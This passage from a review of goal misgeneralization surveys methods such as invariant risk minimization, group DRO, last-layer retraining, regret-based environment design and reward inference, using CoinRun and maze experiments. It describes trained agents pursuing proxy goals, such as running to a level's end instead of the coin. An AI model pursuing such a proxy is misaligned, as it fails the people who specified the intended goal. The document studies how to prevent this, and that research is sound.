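IRM avoided most of the failure, even though its objective includes no information about color. A classifier based on color should be 80 percent confident in one training environment and 90 percent confident in the other, so no single color-based classifier is best in both. One based on the digit should be 75 percent confident everywhere. IRM still scored about 6 points below the grayscale network on the test, so a researcher who knows what the proxy is will do better by deleting it, where that is possible.

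IRM also lowered training accuracy by nearly 17 points. That drop is the right result here, but anyone who chose between the two networks by training accuracy would pick the one that fails.

### Protecting the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, takes a different approach. Rather than look for a rule that is equally valid everywhere, it minimizes the loss of whichever group of training examples is doing worst. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the objective as

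$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat P_g}\bigl[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\bigr]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the numbers inside the model, $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups, $\hat P_g$ is the training data in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss on an input $x$ with label $y$. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. It raises the weights of groups with high loss, and examples from those groups then change the model more.

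The result depends on how researchers define the groups. If they used the two training environments of Colored MNIST, minimizing the worst group's loss would still favor color, because a model that relies on color is right 80 percent of the time in its worse environment, while one that relies on the digit is right at most 75 percent of the time in either. If they instead made a group for each combination of label and color, a model that relies on color would get every example wrong in the groups where the two disagree, so group DRO would push it toward the digit.

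Sagawa and colleagues define groups by combining the label with a suspected proxy. For their Waterbirds dataset, they pasted photographs of water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land. The background matches the bird in about 95 percent of the 4,795 training images, and only 56 show a water bird on land.

| | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 97.0% | 63.7% |
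| **Sampling every group equally often** | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| **Group DRO** | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Equal sampling is much simpler and achieved most of the gain on Waterbirds, but it was less reliable elsewhere. On a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8 percent, slightly below the 66.4 percent from ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7 percent.

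Group DRO also failed with standard settings. On a dataset of celebrity faces, it scored 41.1 percent on the worst group, the same as ordinary training. A large network can fit every training example, including the rare ones, and then no group has a high loss left to reduce. Stopping training early or heavily penalizing large weights fixed this by preventing the network from fitting every example. On Waterbirds with a heavy penalty, ordinary training scored 21.3 percent on the rare group, while group DRO scored 84.6 percent.

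These are large gains from very few distinguishing cases. But someone first had to suspect that the model was relying on the background, and then label the background in every training image. Group DRO gives more weight to the evidence against a proxy that researchers have already identified, whereas IRM is supposed to work even when they haven't identified one.

### Do these methods beat ordinary training?

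Early results for such methods were hard to compare because research groups used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of IRM, introduced a common test called DomainBed. They held out one environment at a time, trained on the rest, and gave every method the same number of attempts at finding good settings. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices.

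The version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) published the next year covers 14 methods, seven image datasets and 58,000 trained models. Ordinary training averaged 66.6 percent accuracy on the held-out environments, IRM 65.4 and group DRO 64.8. The best method, which matches the averages and correlations of features across environments, reached 67.5, but no method's lead over ordinary training was statistically significant. Using a larger network improved ordinary training by 3.7 points, several times the gain from the best method.

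On Colored MNIST, one of the seven datasets, IRM's advantage depended on how the researchers chose its settings. When they chose using examples from the held-out environment, IRM averaged 67.7 percent across the three possible test environments, and ordinary training averaged 57.8. When they used only data from the training environments, the scores were 52.0 and 51.5. This is again the problem with selecting by training accuracy. Models that use color score best in the training environments, so selection brings back the proxy that the penalty was meant to remove. Choosing $\lambda$ therefore requires distinguishing cases, even if the training objective does not.

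DomainBed doesn't quite show that invariance methods don't work on proxies. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in their datasets other than Colored MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to labels. A model trained on photographs might fail to recognize cartoons because it never learned to read drawings, which is closer to a failure of capability than to reliance on a proxy. They also question whether good performance is possible on some of these datasets, and limit their negative result to the conditions they tested.

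Their broader point, which is harder to dismiss, is that each method assumes some particular relationship will stay the same in new environments, and training data alone can't test that assumption. A method that suits one shift can therefore be wrong for another. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reached a compatible conclusion from theory, that how IRM compares with ordinary training depends on the process that generates the data.

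### How many environments are enough?

Colored MNIST has one obvious proxy and two training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) examines what happens when there are more proxies. In its model, each example has some features whose relation to the label never changes and some "environmental features" whose relation to the label depends on the environment. The environmental features have $d_e$ dimensions, and there are $E$ training environments, each assumed to have unlimited data.

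If the features combine linearly, invariant risk minimization (IRM) finds the right predictor when the number of training environments, $E$, is greater than the number of environmental feature dimensions, $d_e$. When $E \le d_e$, its solution relies on environmental features, and there is a predictor that uses only those features and has a lower training loss than the right one.

Suppose the images in two training environments have both a colored digit and a patterned border. Color is the better clue in one environment and the border in the other. A suitable mixture of the two could be equally reliable in both, so it would look like an invariant feature even though neither color nor border is one. A third environment in which both are poor clues would expose the mixture. More proxies allow more mixtures, so researchers need more environments to rule them out. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect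 complex data such as images to have far more environmental dimensions than anyone has training environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for the linear case that required many environments, but in their experiments two were often enough. These results are consistent because an experiment with a single proxy needs only two environments. The success may not carry over to photographs, in which lighting, background, camera and framing can all be proxies at once.

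The result for nonlinear models, which include neural networks, is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that nearly minimizes the IRM objective and is almost indistinguishable from the right predictor on training data. In environments different enough from the training ones, it behaves on nearly all inputs like a predictor from ordinary training. If the environmental features reverse their relation to the label there, its accuracy is close to zero. Avoiding this requires training environments that roughly cover the later ones, and IRM was supposed to make that unnecessary. The proof shows that a bad solution can score almost as well as a good one, but not that training a network would find the bad one, which depends on the network's inductive biases.

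Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, observe that the guarantee covers only feature values that occur in more than one environment. They also find that performance can fall sharply when the proxy is strongly correlated with the label. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, start from evidence that the practical version, IRMv1, fails in various settings, and propose a second invariance condition to complement the original.

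Theoretical support for IRM has also grown. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2024) set out to provide a missing guarantee that solving the original constrained problem also minimizes the largest loss across all environments, including unseen ones. Such a guarantee supports the idea behind IRM more than its practical use, because researchers replaced the constrained problem with a penalty. In a note on Bottou's website, last updated in 2022, Arjovsky and colleagues called making the idea work at scale "a thorny problem" but thought it was too early to give up.

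### Features that a network has learned but does not use

IRM and group DRO both change how the whole network trains, on the assumption that ordinary training produces the wrong features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested that assumption. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every training image. On ordinary test images, it scored 38.4 percent on its worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, the same network scored 94 percent. A network trained only on birds against gray scored 95.5. So the first network could recognize the birds nearly as well as the second, but it often relied on the background when one was present.

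Pretraining on ImageNet had given this network an advantage, so Kirichenko and colleagues ran another test on networks without prior training. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. The task was to classify the bottom picture, but in one version of the training data the digit always corresponded to the bottom picture's class. On test images where the halves disagreed, the network trained on that version scored 0 percent on its worst group. Yet a simple classifier trained on the network's internal features could tell coats from dresses with high accuracy.

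That experiment suggested a quick repair. A network's last layer weighs its features to produce an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the rest of the network and replaced the last layer with a new one, trained on a small dataset in which every group was equally common. On the standard version of Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9 to 92.9 percent, slightly above group DRO's 91.4, while average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2. On the WILDS benchmark of toxic comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6 to 70.1 percent. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet model took minutes on one graphics processor, once the researchers had computed the features.

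If a network has learned the intended feature but relies on another, its failure looks more like a wrong goal than a missing skill. Retraining one layer is a small amount of tuning, so by Shah and colleagues' definition, the network that relied on the digits was capable of sorting coats from dresses, but its behavior was consistent with sorting digits. It therefore counts as a case of goal misgeneralization, although Kirichenko and colleagues describe their work only in terms of spurious correlations and distribution shift.

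Some of these failures don't fit that pattern. When the bottom half showed a car or a truck, which is harder to recognize, and the digit matched it in every training image, the researchers could not recover the intended feature nearly as well, so that network was also missing a skill. When the digit matched in only 99 percent of images, the feature was recoverable again. A few training images where the two didn't match were apparently enough for the network to learn the feature, even though the proxy was almost always right.

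Retraining the last layer is also limited to reweighting what the network already represents. Image models tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people use shape. On images whose texture and shape conflict, a standard ImageNet model followed shape 21.4 percent of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0 percent, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4 percent.

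The larger limitation is the data, because the new layer learns to rely on the bird instead of the background from a training set that includes birds on the wrong background. Later work has reduced how much of this data researchers need. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) found that the method can work when group labels are used only to choose between models. According to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* (2025), it can improve worst-group accuracy even when the retraining set is an imbalanced part of the original training set. The reason is unclear, since experiments did not support the researchers' first explanation. But an imbalanced set can still contain some examples that break the correlation. Without any such examples, retraining gives the new layer no more basis for relying on the bird than the old one had.

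Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods in this field use group labels to choose their settings, including methods that don't use the labels in training.

### The coin that never moves

Arjovsky and colleagues suggested treating reinforcement learning episodes as environments. In CoinRun, one could divide the training levels by scenery, length or number of enemies, and look for a rule that predicts reward equally well in every group. "Reward comes from touching the coin" and "reward comes at the end of the level" would both be right in all of them.

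The method therefore can't distinguish between the two rules. They make the same predictions on every training level, so they have the same loss and penalty in every environment, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Group DRO has no group of levels in which the proxy fails, and training a new last layer on these levels would provide no basis for preferring either rule. The network's inductive biases determine which rule it learns, as in ordinary training. Adding environments doesn't help if the coin stays in the same place. Splitting the levels at random wouldn't help either, because, as Arjovsky and colleagues note, random subsets of one dataset all follow the same distribution.

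Now suppose that the training levels came in two sets, and that the coin was at the end in only some of them:

| Share of levels with the coin at the end | Can an invariance method tell the rules apart? | Does ordinary training favor the coin? |
|---|---|---|
| **100% in both sets** | No | No |
| **90% in both sets** | No, both rules are equally reliable across the sets | Yes, missed coins cost reward |
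| **90% in one set, 60% in the other** | Yes, only the coin is equally reliable in both | Yes, missed coins cost reward |

When the coin sometimes moves, ordinary training already favors it over the end of the level, because only the coin always predicts the reward. In Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels did not match the digit, so color, the proxy, predicted the training labels better than the intended feature did, and ordinary training was bound to prefer it. An invariance penalty helps most in problems like this. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that when some predictor makes no errors in any environment, ordinary training can also find an invariant solution, although it may need data from many environments.

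Goal misgeneralization is usually closer to CoinRun than to Colored MNIST, since by definition the training signal is correct. Invariance and worst-group methods might make training more efficient in such cases. If the coin moved in one level out of a hundred, an agent that always ran to the end would lose only about 1 percent of its reward, and training might never correct it. Group DRO could give those few levels much more weight, as it did for the 56 water birds on land. Researchers would still have to put the moved coins into training, which they would do only if they suspected that the coin's position matters.

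## Can training separate the intended goal from its proxies?

Training can separate a goal from a proxy if it includes cases in which following the proxy earns the agent less reward than pursuing the goal. A small share of such cases can be enough, though how small depends on the task. Regret-based training, a newer method, can find these cases when they are rare and repeat them, without anyone identifying the proxy first. It has mostly worked in simple mazes, but only when the mazes it could choose from included some in which the goal and the proxy differ.

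### Moving the coin in a few levels

The simplest way to break the link between the coin and the end of the level is to put the coin somewhere else in some of the training levels. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents this way. They varied the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly, and plotted the results for shares between 0 and 20 percent.

Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralization became much rarer when just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and larger shares reduced it further. They show the rates only in a graph. They normally trained their agents on 100,000 levels, so 2 percent is about 2,000. Variety in layout and enemies alone had not had this effect.

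Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the experiment included no shares between 0 and 2 percent. That range matters because a proxy might fail in only one situation in a thousand, and developers who had never noticed those situations would have no reason to add more of them.

It also matters how much the two goals differ in the cases that distinguish them. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a square region around that corner, enlarging the region each time. As the region grew, the agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. This is probably because an agent that heads for the corner loses little when the cheese is only a few squares away.

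Ruling out one proxy also leaves the others in place. The agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line had trained only on yellow lines in random places, so it could not use location as a proxy, but it could still use color. To separate shape from color, Langosco and colleagues would have had to train it on lines of other colors too.

### Selecting levels by regret

If distinguishing cases are rare, training could look for them and use them more often. One way to recognize them is by regret, which is the best achievable return in a level minus the agent's return. (Return is the total reward an agent collects, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.) For a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$, with expected return $V(\pi;\theta)$, regret is

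$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Suppose one training level in 1,000 is a distinguishing case, and an agent that follows the proxy loses 1 point there and nothing elsewhere. Its average loss is 0.001. Another agent pursues the intended goal but is slightly clumsy, and loses 0.002 points in every level. Training on average reward favors the agent that follows the proxy, because its average loss is half as large. But its regret on the distinguishing level is 1, while the clumsy agent's regret is never more than 0.002. A trainer that selects levels with high regret will therefore pick the distinguishing level, even if nobody has specified what makes it different, and can keep presenting it until the agent stops following the proxy.

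The method comes from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020). In unsupervised environment design, a developer specifies what can vary in an environment, such as the positions of the walls and the goal, and an algorithm chooses the environments during training. Dennis and colleagues based their algorithm on minimax regret, a rule for decisions under ignorance that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. The rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

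A simpler algorithm would look for the levels where the agent scores lowest. Dennis and colleagues found that this tends to produce mazes with no path to the goal, from which an agent can learn nothing. Regret in such a maze is zero, because even the best possible agent would fail. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later saw the same problem in their own mazes. In most of their tests, about 80 percent of the levels selected for low scores were unsolvable, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary training levels. The resulting agents did badly even on ordinary levels. Group DRO has a related weakness, since it can give more weight to groups whose loss no model could reduce.

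Regret is hard to calculate because the best achievable return is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimated regret by training a second agent alongside the main one. In each round, a third program, the adversary, builds a maze, and both agents attempt it several times. The estimated regret is the second agent's best score minus the main agent's average score. The main agent learns to reduce this number, while the adversary and the second agent learn to increase it. If faster solutions score higher, the adversary does best by building the easiest maze that the main agent still fails, so the mazes get harder as the main agent improves.

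Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on human-designed mazes. On the Labyrinth maze, regret-trained agents succeeded in 40 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for agents trained on low-scoring mazes and none for agents trained on random ones. On a harder maze, the regret-trained agents succeeded in 18 percent of trials and the others in none. These are improvements in skill, because the experiment did not include a proxy that agents could pursue instead of the goal.

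### Why a high average score is not enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied the idea to goal misgeneralization. They first proved that an agent can do almost perfectly in training while following a proxy everywhere. Scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. As before, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the shares of distinguishing levels in training and in deployment. An agent that follows the proxy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others. Its average return on the training levels $\Lambda^{\text{train}}$ therefore satisfies

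$$V(\pi_{\text{proxy}};\Lambda^{\text{train}})\ \ge\ \max_{\pi}V(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{train}})-\alpha$$

In practice, training stops short of the best possible policy. If it can stop anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, it can stop at the policy that follows the proxy. If that policy loses more than $C$ on each distinguishing level, it loses more than $\beta C$ on average in deployment. With $\alpha=0.001$, $\beta=1$ and $C=0.9$, an agent following the proxy is within 0.001 of the best average return in training but more than 0.9 below the best in deployment. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Whether it happens depends on inductive biases, as it did in the original CoinRun training.

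Their other main result concerns an agent trained to minimize its worst-case regret:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Here $\Lambda$ can be any distribution over the available levels, and $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average regret on it. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy acts optimally in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution, including the one it will meet in deployment, regardless of how common the distinguishing levels were in ordinary training. Conversely, any policy whose return stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every possible shift has worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum.

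This guarantee is much stronger than the one for average return, but it assumes the trainer can find the levels with the highest regret, however rare they are. If the trainer finds only levels with nearly the highest regret, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the shortfall in regret.

The guarantee also weakens when the agent cannot see everything relevant. Suppose some levels have two identical doors, with a coin worth 1 point behind one, and the agent can open only one door. It can only guess, so its average regret is 0.5. A trainer that selects the levels with the highest regret will keep selecting these, although the agent has nothing more to learn from them. If the agent's regret on levels with a moved coin is 0.4, the agent may never practice on those levels. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* describes this kind of stagnation and proposes a refined objective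 to overcome it.

### Mice in mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their theory on three tasks adapted from Langosco and colleagues, in which a mouse moves through a small maze with randomly placed walls. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a good strategy. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that keeps collecting keys wastes time.

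The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in 10, and also tried training with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. They tested each agent on 256 levels, most of them distinguishing. Their baseline was domain randomization, which draws training levels at random from a fixed distribution.

| Task | Intended goal | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed |
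|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheese in the Corner** | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| **Cheese on a Dish** | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| **Keys and Chests** | Open chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the baseline agents did badly on the test levels. They were still capable, since they did well on ordinary levels, and on the test levels they still reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

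Two of the three tasks needed about five times the 2 percent share that had been enough in CoinRun, so 2 percent is not a safe rule. The threshold also depends on how easily a network can learn each feature. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers gave the dish six layers of the agent's input and the cheese only one, to make the dish easier to learn. When each had one layer, all the methods, including domain randomization, were fairly robust even at small shares.

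They compared the baseline with two regret-based methods. Robust prioritized level replay stores 4,096 levels. It sometimes draws new levels from the training distribution and estimates the agent's regret on them, and at other times trains the agent on stored levels. The levels with the highest regret stay in the store. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and estimates the agent's regret on the edited versions. In the main experiments, these edits could copy a distinguishing level with slight changes but couldn't turn an ordinary level into one.

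Both methods need an estimate of the best achievable return. One version used the highest return the agent had achieved on that level. The other calculated it exactly, which was possible only because the mazes were so small. For each level of Keys and Chests, the program compared 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect items.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method avoided goal misgeneralization when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, while the baseline needed 10 percent. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share the researchers tested. When only one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, a whole training run would draw just a few dozen such levels, judging by the settings they list. ACCEL can fill its store with edited copies of those levels, which probably explains much of its advantage over simple replay.

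The regret-based methods also used more computation, because measuring regret requires extra attempts at levels. Their training runs took about 80 minutes on the two cheese tasks, compared with 40 for domain randomization. To test whether more training would close the gap, the researchers ran domain randomization on Cheese on a Dish for 1.5 billion steps instead of 200 million. At a share of one in 1,000, the agent gradually stopped following the dish. At lower shares, the extra training helped progressively less, and domain randomization still did worse than most regret-based methods had done after 200 million steps, so computation alone does not explain the difference, at least in that task.

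### What regret-based training needs

For this to work, the trainer needs levels in which the goal and the proxy can be told apart, a correct reward in those levels, and a search method that finds them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can provide the levels and the reward, and many of their experiments test the search method.

The search failed most clearly in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate the best achievable return from the agent's own past scores. The distinguishing levels have few chests, so the agent is unlikely to achieve a high return on them by chance. The estimate then stays too low, the agent's regret looks small, and the trainer passes over the levels that the agent most needs. ACCEL succeeded when the best achievable return was calculated exactly. This is a serious limitation because nobody can calculate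 that return for most real tasks.

Every regret-based method that relied on estimates also stopped working when distinguishing levels became rare enough. An agent that does well on average can still do badly in particular levels. The researchers took one agent from each training setup for Cheese in the Corner and tested it on 122 copies of the same maze, with the cheese in a different place each time. Some regret-trained agents did badly when the cheese was in certain positions.

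Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect adversaries to get better at finding or constructing high-regret levels as AI systems become more capable. But even a better adversary cannot find a level that the developer's settings do not allow. Regret-based training did not help when it began with no distinguishing levels and the edits couldn't move the cheese. In a separate test, ACCEL avoided goal misgeneralization without any distinguishing levels to start from, but the researchers had to let its edits move the cheese anywhere.

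A developer with a good simulator might not have to think of the cheese specifically, because the simulator could vary almost everything. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite simulators and models that generate environments as reasons to think training can cover a very wide range of situations. Even when the distinguishing levels in training put the cheese only in a region around the corner, some regret-based agents learned to find it anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization did badly in this test whatever the size of the region.

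The method needs a correct reward, which may be harder to provide outside games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions can be wrong in the unusual situations that their method selects, and seeking high regret could then make the problem worse. Suppose a programming error gives 10 points for running into a particular wall. An agent that ignores the wall and collects the coin would appear to have high regret, so the trainer would select that level and teach the agent to run into the wall.

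In some cases that separate the intended goal from its proxies, such as the choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the designers may not have decided what the correct reward is. Regret-based training can bring such a case to their attention only if the reward already differs between the two choices.

### Is this only data coverage?

All of this could be a problem of data coverage. A researcher who had never heard of goal misgeneralization could describe the coin's fixed position in CoinRun as a gap in the training distribution and recommend the same fix.

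Regret-based training seems to support this objection. Dennis and colleagues developed it to improve agents' skills, and *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) applies the same principle without reference to goals. It looks for regret bounds that hold across all the test distributions it considers, which are reweightings of the training data. The trainers that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used also received no description of the proxy, so they would select a level just as readily if the agent had high regret because it could not find its way through the walls.

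The usual reply is that the goal framing tells researchers which data to add. A platform game can vary in its scenery, length, number of enemies and many other ways, and the advice to "cover more situations" gives no reason to start with the coin's position. Asking what else the agent could be pursuing gives one, because an obvious answer in CoinRun is the end of the level, where the coin always was in training. Reweighting the existing levels would not have been enough. Researchers had to add levels with the coin elsewhere, and adding 2,000 of these helped more than adding any number of the original kind would have.

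This reply is convincing for CoinRun, but it benefits from hindsight, because Langosco and colleagues already knew that their test would move the coin when they chose to move it in training. In a harder test, one group of researchers would guess the likely proxies and add training cases that separate them from the goal, while another group would add the same number of varied cases without thinking about goals. Both sets of agents would then face situations that neither group had seen. Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran such a comparison, and Langosco and colleagues leave to future work the question of which kinds of variety are most useful for learning robust goals.

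The reply is weaker for regret-based training, because the algorithm can find levels that distinguish the goal from its proxy without anyone first guessing what the proxy is. The goal framing instead contributed to the design of the experiments. It gave Abdel Sadek and colleagues a reason to vary the cheese's position and led them to check whether the failing agents were going to the corner or getting lost.

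The objection is right that the remedy is data, and that some of the best tools for finding it are described without reference to goals. But more depends on which data researchers choose than the objection implies, and so far the more specific advice about that choice has come from the goal framing. Neither framing can supply distinguishing cases that developers cannot create before deployment. For that problem, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a different approach, in which an agent learns to recognize unfamiliar situations and can ask an expert what to do.

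## Can a system defer when its goal is ambiguous?

A system can defer if it has more than one candidate for its goal, the intended goal is among them, and it isn't too confident in a wrong one. Recognizing unusual situations is not enough, because the intended goal and a proxy can favor different actions even in a situation that looks ordinary. Deference is most useful where developers could not create cases in training that distinguish the two, since the system can ask when it first meets such a case. But someone has to be available to answer, and the system needs a reason to ask.

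### Unfamiliar inputs and ambiguous goals

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) starts from the view that distribution shift is inevitable. It proposes training agents to identify unfamiliar situations and then to stop and ask an expert for help, and it uses CoinRun as the test case. But an unfamiliar input and an ambiguous goal are different problems, and either can occur without the other:

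| CoinRun level | Does the screen look unusual? | Do "get the coin" and "go to the end" conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal colors, coin at the end** | No | No |
| **Altered contrast, coin at the end** | Yes | No |
| **Normal colors, coin moved** | Barely | Yes |
| **Altered contrast, coin moved** | Yes | Yes |

A detector of unusual inputs would flag both levels with altered contrast. That could be useful, since the agent might get stuck there. But it could easily miss the level with normal colors and a moved coin, where the agent most needs to ask about its goal, because the agent has seen similar coins, platforms and scenery many times.

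Theoretical work on asking for help has the same difficulty. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) analyzes an agent that can ask a mentor what to do at any step. The agent's score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so small risks compound. With a 0.1 percent risk at each of 1,000 steps, it has about a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The aim is an agent that eventually does nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that acts by itself if its current state is close to relevant states it has already asked about, and otherwise asks.

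Such a rule depends on how it measures closeness. Two CoinRun screens that differ only in the coin's position are almost identical pixel by pixel, but they require different moves. A measure that gave the coin's position enough weight would separate them, but designers would have to know that the position matters to choose that measure.

An agent could instead ask when its internal signals suggest uncertainty, for example when it rates several moves about equally or expects little reward. The original CoinRun agent would probably have given little warning, because its estimates of future reward did not noticeably depend on the coin. A rule based on those estimates might trigger a request only after the agent had reached the end of the level and earned nothing, with the coin far behind it.

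### Treating the reward as evidence

A system can represent an ambiguous goal by inferring which goals the designer might have had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as a definition of it. The paper covers rewards that leave something out, whereas in goal misgeneralization the training reward is correct. But in both cases, several goals fit everything that happened in training.

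In their example, a designer builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, so the designer doesn't think to penalize lava. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how many steps it takes on each kind of ground. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the designer wrote, $w^*$ the weights that capture what the designer wants, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. The method assumes that

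$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \exp\Bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,\big|\,\xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here $\xi$ is a path the robot might take, $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of that path, and $\pi$ gives the probability of each path when the robot follows the written reward. In words, a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to training behavior the designer would like, and $\beta$ sets how reliably designers do this. The robot then uses the written weights to infer a probability for each possible set of intended weights.

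No path in training crosses lava, so the intended weight on lava doesn't affect this calculation. The written reward therefore gives no evidence about whether the designer likes lava, hates it or doesn't care, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

That uncertainty affects the robot's behavior only if its planning accounts for it. Suppose the robot considers three possible values for a step on lava, +5, 0 and −5. These average 0, so a robot that maximizes average reward will treat lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot instead choose the path that does best under the least favorable weights, which here means treating lava as −5 and going around it.

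"Inverse Reward Design" tested a robot on maps where lava covered 5 percent of the ground. When the robot had a separate feature for each kind of ground, it reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, it had no feature for lava and received only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava when the designer's reward used those numbers directly. All the methods did much worse when the reward instead used the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for a target.

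In another of their tests, which is closer to CoinRun, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, some squares registered as grass on one sensor and as a target on the other. A robot that optimized the reward as written might go to those squares. The robot that inferred the reward could not determine which sensor the designer cared about, so it went to a target that both sensors recognized.

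This kind of caution works only if some option is acceptable under every candidate goal. An agent that must choose between a yellow gem and a red line, after training only on yellow lines, has no such option. Caution can also make an agent miss benefits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as unexpected lava, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. They also acknowledge that the method can't be expected to work unless the robot's set of possible rewards includes a reasonable approximation of the true one.

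### Several predictors from the same labels

Neural networks do not normally produce a list of possible goals. Training several copies with different random seeds might produce one, since copies with equal test scores can behave differently in new conditions. But if the network's inductive biases favor the same proxy in every run, all the copies will follow it, and their agreement will be misleading.

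Researchers can instead train the predictors to disagree. In a simple version, they train two predictors, $f_1$ and $f_2$, on the same labeled examples, and also show them unlabeled examples from the new conditions:

$$\min_{f_1,f_2}\ L(f_1)+L(f_2)+\lambda\,A(f_1,f_2)$$

$L$ is a predictor's error on the labeled data, and $A$ measures how much the two predictors agree on the unlabeled data. Both must fit the labels, but the loss is lower if they do so in different ways. In CoinRun, one might learn to predict reward from the coin and the other from the end of the level. If they disagree on a new level, the system has a reason to ask, and the answer shows which predictor to trust. If $\lambda$ is too large, however, the predictors will disagree only because that lowers $A$.

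Stuart Armstrong, who cofounded Aligned AI, has developed a related idea called concept extrapolation. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, define it as the ability to safely extend a concept, feature or goal defined in one context to a more general one. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes a system that learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The system then becomes able to change the words, which produces unsmiling faces labeled "happy". Armstrong wants the system to notice that the face and text no longer match, and to generate a separate candidate reward from each. Aligned AI released a test of this ability for image classifiers, described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*.

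The right number of candidates isn't obvious. Armstrong describes a set of images in which one handwritten digit sits above another, with both digits zeros in the first class and ones in the second. People see two features, the top and bottom digits, but every curve of every digit also predicts the class. Unlabeled images with a zero above a one show that the two digits can differ, while images that mix halves of digits would suggest other features. The unlabeled data therefore determine which candidates are worth considering.

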